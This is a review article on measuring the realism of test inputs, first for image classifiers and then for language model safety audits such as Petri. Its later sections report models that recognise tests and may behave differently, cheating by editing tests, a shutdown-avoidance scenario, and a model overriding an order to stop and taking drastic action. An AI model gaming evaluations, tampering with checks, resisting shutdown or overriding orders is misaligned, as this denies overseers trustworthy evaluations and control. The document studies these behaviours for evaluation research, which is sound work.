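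Maryam and colleagues paid 364 people to make these checks. Two people looked at each picture and either chose a class or said it showed none of the classes. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion, an image generator the researchers adapted to each task, at the larger of two noise settings.

| Task | Changed answers | Valid, according to both people | Valid and still the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
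| MNIST digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN house numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The share of searches in the table that exposed a confirmed fault ranged from 4% for house numbers to 86% for pizzas. Counting changed answers would hide the differences between the five tasks, because every search changed the classifier's answer. A more advanced generative model isn't always better. On MNIST, a small generative adversarial network produced 42 confirmed faults from 96 changed answers.

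### Invalid tests can inflate coverage

Asking people to judge every picture's realism is slow, so researchers have looked for automatic checks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes studies that measure the distance between the original picture and the altered one. Other researchers use a validator, a program that checks whether a test input belongs to the domain the network is meant to handle.

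*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) used a validator to examine three test generators. DeepXplore changes a picture's lighting, covers a patch or alters small squares, and looks for pictures on which several networks disagree. DLFuzz adds slight noise. DeepConcolic adapts from ordinary software testing a method that combines running a program with reasoning about its possible paths.

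Dola and colleagues' validator is a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same data as the classifier. It scores each picture by how probable the picture is given its code. To choose the threshold, they used pictures of clothing as examples of invalid inputs for digit classifiers, and CIFAR-10 pictures for house-number classifiers.

The validator rejected 42% of the generated tests on average, including every test from DeepConcolic. The rejected tests still made the testing look more thorough by common measures such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen level on at least one test. In ordinary software, an invalid input runs only the code that checks inputs and handles errors. A classifier has no separate part for handling invalid inputs, so meaningless pictures activate many of the same neurons as meaningful ones.

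In one digit classifier with 52 neurons, the first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore covered 36 neurons and the first 100 invalid ones covered 35. Together they covered 42, so adding the invalid tests raised coverage from 0.69 to 0.81. Across all the networks, generators and coverage measures in the study, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of cases. An engineer who keeps adding tests to increase coverage may therefore end up collecting invalid ones.

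### Generating only valid tests

Dola and colleagues then used the VAE to guide the search itself. DeepXplore alters a picture by following the slope of an objective $g(x)$, which rises when the networks disagree and when more neurons are active. The new method follows the slope of

$$g(x) + \lambda\,p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability from the VAE and $\lambda$ sets its weight. It keeps a picture only if the networks disagree about it and $p(x)$ is above the validator's threshold. From 200 starting pictures per dataset, this produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as DeepXplore for digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

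However, the same VAE guided the search and checked the results, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would accept the new tests. Another validator might reject them. For one digit classifier, the VAE rejected fewer than 1% of DLFuzz's tests, but a validator based on PixelCNN++ rejected all of them.

### Do validators agree with people?

Riccio and Tonella compared the VAE validator with human judgment. They also tested SelfOracle, another VAE validator, which needs no examples of invalid inputs because its threshold depends only on the share of training pictures it may reject, set at 0.01% in this study. The test inputs came from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and three other generators. Two of these three, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, alter the numbers inside a generative model. The third, DeepJanus, converts a digit into a line drawing and moves its control points.

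Each generator made 100 digits and 100 house numbers, always starting from a 5. All except DeepJanus also made 20 pictures from ImageNet pizzas. Two of the 220 human assessors judged each picture, and Riccio and Tonella left out pictures on which the two disagreed. The pairs agreed on at least 93% of the digits from each generator, but on only 68% to 76% of the house numbers, which are small and often blurry.

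In the table, "label kept" is the share of valid pictures that people still read as a 5.

| Generator | Digits: valid to SelfOracle | Digits: valid to people | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid to SelfOracle | House numbers: valid to people | House numbers: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 35% | 81% | 92% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 85% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
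| Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 100% | 99% | 54% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 100% | 93% | 1% | 61% | 9% |

People accepted 90% of Sinvad's house numbers as valid, but fewer than one in ten of those still showed the original 5. Averaged over the five generators, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. Neither validator could have caught this, because a VAE checks whether a picture resembles the training data as a whole, and a 1 resembles house numbers as much as a 5 does.

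Averaged over the three datasets, the validators accepted 84% of the tests and agreed with people 78% of the time. A validator that accepted everything would have agreed with people about 88% of the time, because people accepted most of the pictures, though Riccio and Tonella call 78% a good match. Of the 95 pictures that both people rejected, SelfOracle also rejected 29. All 29 were DeepJanus house numbers, and SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 pictures in that group, including 46 that people recognised. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every picture, although people saw some of Sinvad's as meaningless jumbles of familiar textures.

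These results also change how we should read the 42% that Dola and colleagues reported, because their validator rejected 65 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people recognised. Much of what it marks as invalid is therefore readable but unlike the training data, such as a clear digit on a background that isn't completely black.

### Checks designed for one task

More recent work often checks only the part of a picture that matters for the task. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024), Baresi, Hu and colleagues used diffusion models to change the weather and surroundings in a driving simulator. Their validator finds the road in the original and altered pictures and rejects the altered one if the road's shape has changed too much. They report that it wrongly accepted as few as 3% of invalid pictures. In 108 simulations, the new scenes exposed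 600 failures in four lane-keeping systems, 20 times as many as the simulator's own conditions did.

This check preserves the correct answer better than a VAE does, because a lane-keeping system should steer the same way if the road hasn't moved. But it doesn't make the whole scene realistic, because Baresi and colleagues changed only the camera images. A car in a snowy scene, for example, still grips the road as if it were dry.

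*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a company that uses pictures to find faults in power lines. The company adds artificial snow to photographs from South Korea to prepare its software for Canada. The paper's validator compares each altered picture with its original on 13 measures. Low-confidence cases go to a person, and the validator is updated with the answers. Its accuracy averaged 97%. Using many measures raised accuracy by 15% on average compared with using a VAE's error alone.

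People still check the realism of other generators' outputs. *RBT4DNN* (2025) uses a text-to-image model to generate test pictures from written requirements, and its authors inspected random samples themselves.

Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, might take over some of this work. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asks such models separately whether a picture looks natural and whether a description matches it. The answer to the second question could reveal a lost label, which VAE validators can't detect. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), some leading models assessed AI-generated pictures more accurately than the people in the study did.

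Neither study tested these models on pictures that a search had altered to fool a classifier, so the models may do worse as validators. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) also warns that model judges can favour outputs from related models and change their verdicts when someone slightly rewords the prompt. It would be sensible to use a judge unrelated to the generator and send its less confident verdicts to a person.

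### Nearly blank pictures pass and rare ones fail

Density models often assign high likelihood to simple unfamiliar images, so a validator built on one can make the same mistake. Dola and colleagues knew about this problem and chose MNIST and SVHN partly to avoid it.

Even on MNIST, the validators seem to have had trouble with simple pictures. DeepXplore's lighting change made some digits almost completely white or black. Both validators accepted all 18 DeepXplore digits that people rejected. Riccio and Tonella don't say how many of the 18 were nearly blank, but a VAE can easily reconstruct a nearly blank picture because it has so little detail.

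Validators also reject some real pictures. At the threshold Dola and colleagues chose, their validator rejected 2.4% of the SVHN test set, or about 600 real photographs of house numbers. These may include some of the most useful tests.

Generators that favour typical pictures have the same drawback. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, moved each latent vector $w$ towards the average vector $\bar{w}$:

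$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

A smaller $\psi$ gives a more typical picture. On MNIST, lowering $\psi$ from 1 to 0.6 raised the share of tests that people accepted from 44% to 80%, but reduced the average perceptual difference between them from 0.194 to 0.152. Lowering $\psi$ gradually, and only as far as necessary for each picture, gave an acceptance rate of 60% and an average difference of 0.252. Each percentage comes from only 25 tests, so the exact values are uncertain.

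People can also discard realistic cases. Ghobari and colleagues give a white-out as an example of an invalid picture, because even an expert couldn't find a fault in the power line. But Canadian cameras record white-outs. Leaving such pictures out makes sense when measuring how many faults the software finds. Engineers also need to know whether it reports that the line isn't visible or wrongly reports that the line is fine. To test this, they should keep the picture and change the expected answer to a refusal to judge.

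### Attackers can send invalid inputs

An attacker can send images that a camera wouldn't produce. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel changes like DLFuzz's more relevant to testing security than ordinary use, since such changes rarely occur in the world unless a camera malfunctions. An attacker's freedom depends on the system. Someone who uploads a file can choose every pixel, but someone who holds a printed pattern up to a camera is limited to details that survive printing and photography.

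Suppose a lock opens when it recognises its owner's face, and a tester finds a pattern of static that opens it. The fault is serious, even though the pattern is invalid by Riccio and Tonella's definition because nobody could say whose face it shows. The pattern has no original label to preserve, but the lock should stay shut for every meaningless picture, so any that opens it is a real failure.

Dola and colleagues suggest placing an OOD detector in front of a network so that the network processes only the inputs that pass. Engineers can then leave out the blocked inputs when they test the network, but they still need them to test the detector. If they delete every invalid picture before testing, they won't discover that nearly blank digits get past the detector. They could instead keep the invalid pictures in a separate set and exclude them from the network's coverage figures.

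## How can the realism of a prompt be measured?

Developers test a language model before release to find out what it will do for its users. As with image classifiers, a search only for failures tends to find inputs that users would never send. A language model can also often detect that it is being tested and may then behave differently, so an unrealistic prompt can hide a failure that users would see.

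*Project* (Roger, 2025), an informal proposal, describes two ways people currently search for bad behaviour in models. Some use any prompt that works, including jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training). They find many failures, but these are weak evidence about ordinary use. Others write scenarios that resemble real ones. Their results are more relevant, but without a measure of realism nobody can compare methods or settle arguments about cherry-picking.

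### Why likelihood misleads

One measure of a prompt's realism is the probability that a language model trained on user messages gives it. Such a model is autoregressive, like PixelCNN, but it predicts tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of pixel values. A realistic prompt can still have a low probability, just as any particular long sequence of fair coin tosses does.

Roger's example is a log with millisecond timestamps, such as a coding assistant might receive. A day has 86.4 million milliseconds, so a random time of day carries about 26 bits of information. Ten independent timestamps carry about 264 bits, so every ordinary log is practically unique, and even a perfect model of users gives any particular one a probability below 1 in $10^{79}$.

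Short messages have the same problem. Roger reports that an older language model, after seeing several of AdvBench's short harmful requests, gave another one a probability of about $2^{-30}$, or one in a billion. A million messages from the same source would have only a 0.1% chance of including that exact request, but the messages that did appear would be about as improbable. We therefore can't tell from this probability whether someone had to search for the prompt.

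Asking whether a prompt looks realistic doesn't work either, because a prompt can look realistic and still be of a kind that almost never occurs. The millisecond digits of ten timestamps in a log have $10^{30}$ possible combinations, and all of them look equally realistic. Suppose one combination in $10^{15}$ makes a model misbehave, much as tiny pixel changes can fool an image classifier. An efficient search might find one, but a service that received a billion such logs a day would encounter one about every 2,700 years.

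### How far did someone have to search?

Roger proposes measuring how much selection went into a prompt. Developers would train a model, called SIM, to imitate benign users. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, so each seed makes SIM produce one particular prompt. If users will send a million prompts, testers can use only the prompts from the first million seeds. If SIM imitates users well, testers are likely to find a failure only if real use is likely to produce one.

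Suppose one prompt in a million triggers the failure. The chance that a million real prompts include at least one of these is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 0.63$$

and the chance is the same for a million prompts from SIM. The timestamps no longer matter. Picking one of the first million seeds takes about 20 bits, however many random digits the prompt contains, because the tester doesn't choose those digits.

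Trying a million seeds is slow, so Roger suggests using one seed between 1 and 1,000 for the first half of a prompt and another for the second half. This still allows a million combinations, but a tester can read the 1,000 openings, pick the most promising and try 1,000 endings for it, which takes only 2,000 samples. A more general version lets the tester change seeds at any token and converts the whole list of seeds and switching points into one number. Testers could also apply it to existing attacks by working out which seeds would reproduce them.

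Roger doesn't report testing the method. The method assumes that SIM captures the distribution of user prompts perfectly, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic but probably fine. That judgment may be too optimistic for rare failures. A kind of prompt that makes up one in a million user prompts hardly affects SIM's training, so SIM might produce it ten times too often or never. The method also excludes malicious users by design.

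### Weighing failures by how often they will arise

Some inputs are easier to describe than to produce. Nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a factoring contest, so no tester can write a prompt that contains them. A model could still behave badly whenever it saw them. In relaxed adversarial training, an adversary therefore only has to describe a class of inputs, $\alpha$, on which the model is likely to behave unacceptably. To keep the adversary from choosing absurd classes, the method weighs each one by its chance of arising in use:

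$$P(\text{bad}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(x \in \alpha)\; P(\text{bad} \mid x \in \alpha)$$

Suppose one request in a million is written in Latin verse, and a model fails on one in ten of these. Such failures then occur in one request in ten million. If one request in a hundred is a question about medicines, and the model fails on one in 10,000 of these, such failures occur in one request in a million. The medical failure therefore matters ten times as much, though a tester would find the Latin verse failure sooner.

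The formula counts failures in only one class, so it underestimates the total unless that class contains nearly all of them. It also needs a trustworthy estimate of $P(x \in \alpha)$, which the proposal gets by asking a more capable version of the model being trained. A model that imitates users, like SIM, might give a more objective estimate, since developers could count how often its samples fall in the class. However, they would need many millions of samples for a class as rare as one in a million.

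Sampling realistic prompts and waiting for a failure has the same problem of scale. Suppose 1,000 sampled prompts produce no failure. If we considered every failure rate equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the next million prompts is still $10^6/(10^6 + 1{,}001)$, or 99.9%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability $p$, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt can have a small but measurable $p$ even if it has never produced a failure. The paper converts $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest score among $n$ prompts grows roughly linearly with $\log n$. The paper fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger $n$.

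For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have a $p$ of at least one in $10^6$, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least one in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts also multiplies it by two thirds. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have a $p$ of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

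The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest $p$ among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% underestimated the risk.

The forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. In these experiments they did, because a language model wrote both sets from the same instructions. The results therefore support the extrapolation, but they don't show that anyone can collect test prompts that match real ones.

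### Probes for test-like prompts

Another way to measure realism is to check whether the tested model processes a prompt as a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, did this with linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. For each token in a prompt, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for text about being tested, did the same for text about being deployed, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe. To score a new prompt, they multiplied each token's activations by the corresponding numbers in the probe, added up the products, and averaged these sums over the tokens.

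The probe used in the study had an AUROC of 0.816 for separating descriptions of testing from descriptions of deployment, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.517 for a random probe. The 0.816 figure is somewhat optimistic because the probe's layer was chosen as the best of 80 on the same data. The probe also flagged many prompts from existing deception tests as test-like, from 37% in one dataset to 100% in another, in which a model is tempted to trade on inside information.

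A probe can respond to features that merely tend to accompany tests. This one gave test-like scores to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems, and the prompts it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. It would therefore rate a homework problem pasted in by a student as unrealistic.

Asking the model directly is simpler, but the answer depends on how the question is worded. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that prompts designed to reveal one model family's ability to recognize tests don't transfer to other families, and that a fixed set of prompts can underestimate this ability by up to 0.08 AUROC. Waiting for a model to mention a test unprompted misses even more, since models that don't reason in writing mention one less than 1% of the time.

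### Comparing tests with real conversations

Many current safety tests are whole conversations. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, gives an auditor model a short instruction describing a situation. The auditor writes the user's messages and simulates the results of any tools that the tested model, called the target, tries to use.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measure the realism of a coding audit by its realism win rate. A judge model receives a transcript of the audit and a transcript of real use and has to pick out the audit. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the wrong transcript. If the judge can't distinguish the two, the rate is 50%.

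They applied this to coding tasks in which the target could cheat by changing a test that its code could not possibly pass. Giving the auditor real system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model), tool definitions and code raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. These real materials helped much less in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate there stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the real materials then raised it by only 4.3 percentage points.

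The win rate also depends on the subject of the real conversations. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to mistake conversations with harmful requests for tests. This again confuses rare inputs with unrealistic ones. A test about a user in crisis may get a low score because such conversations are uncommon, even if it closely resembles the real ones. Comparing it with similar real conversations would help, but Kissane and colleagues had only 25 to 30 real transcripts in each reference set.

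The closest published follow-up to Roger's idea of imitating users seems to be *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, though it doesn't test seed selection. It gave a language model many real user prompts, each with a short description, and let Petri's auditor request new prompts from that model by description. The opening message's win rate rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell generated messages from real ones, but the whole conversation's win rate didn't improve.

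The judge's written reasoning suggests why. It mentioned unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases, down from 21%, but still often mentioned the harmful subject and a story that developed too neatly. This is a problem for Roger's plan to extend seed selection to long conversations, because a model can imitate single messages well without reproducing how real conversations develop.

### Refining a test with the target's help

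Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, spend extra computation on every step of a Petri test. They call the method critique refinement. In the version they used for their main results:

1. The auditor writes four candidates for its next message or tool result.
2. A separate copy of the target criticises each candidate and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
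3. The auditor rewrites the candidate. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real. Each candidate goes through this twice.
4. The four survivors compete in pairs, and the winner becomes the next step of the test.

They also developed DISH, which runs the target inside a real coding harness, the software that normally connects a model to files and tools. For Claude models, the harness was Claude Code. The table gives realism win rates, as judged by the target model. The coding tests used a separate set of 24 instructions, so the two pairs of columns aren't directly comparable.

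| Target | General tests: ordinary Petri | General tests: critique refinement | Coding tests: ordinary Petri | Coding tests: real harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement helped with all four targets, but Opus 4.8 still identified the test in 93% of comparisons. The harness made a statistically significant difference only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining the harness with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target in the coding tests, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

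Part of the remaining gap comes from the simulation rather than the subject matter. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and had the auditor recreate the rest, so each simulated session had the same task as the real one. The better of the two techniques still gave a win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

The auditor also follows its instructions less closely in the refined tests. A judge model rated how faithfully it carried out each instruction on a scale from 0 to 1, and for GPT-5.5 the average fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The researchers traced this to GPT-5.5's critiques, only about 9% of which mentioned the specific goal of the test, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Its suggestions therefore often removed the situation that the test was meant to create. A conversation that never presents the intended temptation can be very realistic without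 testing anything. But this doesn't explain all of the improvement, because win rates also rose on the instructions that the auditor still followed closely.

### Realism or the model's taste?

In the main experiments, copies of the same model criticise the test, choose between versions and judge the result, so a higher score could mean only that the test better matches that model's idea of real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked this for the coding tests by having GPT-5.5 judge the tests of Opus 4.8 and vice versa. Both techniques still improved on ordinary Petri, though by varying amounts. A quirk of one model therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement, but the two models may share misconceptions about what users write.

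The results for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, show that a judge's preferences can differ from realism. In an earlier version of the method, Haiku preferred ordinary Petri tests to real conversations 66% of the time, and refinement raised this to 83%. The tests can't have been more realistic than real conversations, so these preferences were errors. Reversing Haiku's answers after refinement would correctly identify the tests 83% of the time. The goal should therefore be 50%, because pushing the rate higher makes the two groups easier to separate.

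Judges can also be inconsistent. Ahlqvist and colleagues found cases where a judge preferred one transcript to a second and the second to a third, but the third to the first. Giving each transcript a single realism score cannot reproduce these preferences.

Whether the judge's preferences are a problem depends on what the score is for. If developers want to keep the target from recognising the test, the target's own assessment is highly relevant. There is also some independent evidence that refinement helps: one of the researchers rated 65 transcripts by how explicitly the target's output mentioned being tested, and the ratings were lower with refinement for all four targets. But neither the score nor these ratings help much if developers want to know how often a failure will occur in use, because the target might fail to recognise refined tests even when they describe situations that almost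 never arise.

A stricter check would be to train a classifier to tell refined tests from real transcripts, then try it on new examples of both. It could find differences that a judge following a written prompt misses. Alternatively, developers can take real conversations and have the new model continue them. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work in which models tested this way suspected a test about as rarely as they did in real use. With this method, developers don't have to imitate the user's earlier messages, but they can only start from situations that have already occurred.

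### How much does a test-like appearance change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Kissane and colleagues raised the average win rate to 32.8%, which meant their judge could still identify about two tests in three. The increase didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the coding tasks. The researchers suggest that behaviour might change only when a model is nearly certain whether it is in a test.

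Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to hide its knowledge of hazardous science, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a note that the model was in deployment recovered 83% of the lost accuracy. However, the model may have followed the note instead of the earlier instruction, so this isn't evidence that models hide knowledge without being instructed to.

Wording alone can make a prompt look like a test to a model. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write some paragraphs in the style of AI researchers, with technical terms and citations, and others in the style of ordinary users. The researcher style raised the rate at which models classified a conversation as a test by 13% to 27%. The effect persisted when the system prompt described the model as deployed.

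Baek and colleagues argue that models may misbehave in tests because they are trying to please researchers who seem to want interesting results. If so, an unrealistic test could exaggerate bad behaviour as well as hide it. One reason they give is that models misbehave even when they recognise a test, which wouldn't make sense if the models were hiding bad intentions. This evidence is weak because, when models were told they were deployed, they classified only 15% to 55% of conversations as tests.

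After critique refinement of the tests, judge models gave Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash higher scores for concerning behaviour, and GPT-5.5 lower scores. Sonnet 4.6 complied more often with harmful requests hidden in routine work. In one unrefined test, the system prompt openly described a drug marketplace, and the model refused to help. In the refined version, which read like normal shop software, it searched for sellers and objected only a turn later.

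GPT-5.5's score fell mainly because it took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. In one ordinary test, set in a power station, it reported pollution to the regulator and overrode an order to stop. In the refined version, there was no such order and a manager was within reach. GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the decision to management.

These changes don't show how much the appearance of a test matters, because the refined tests were also longer, put less pressure on the target and stated harmful intentions less openly. Any of these differences could change the behaviour of a model that never suspected a test. A cleaner experiment would keep the request, the tools and the pressure the same, vary only a cue such as writing style, and measure what the model does.
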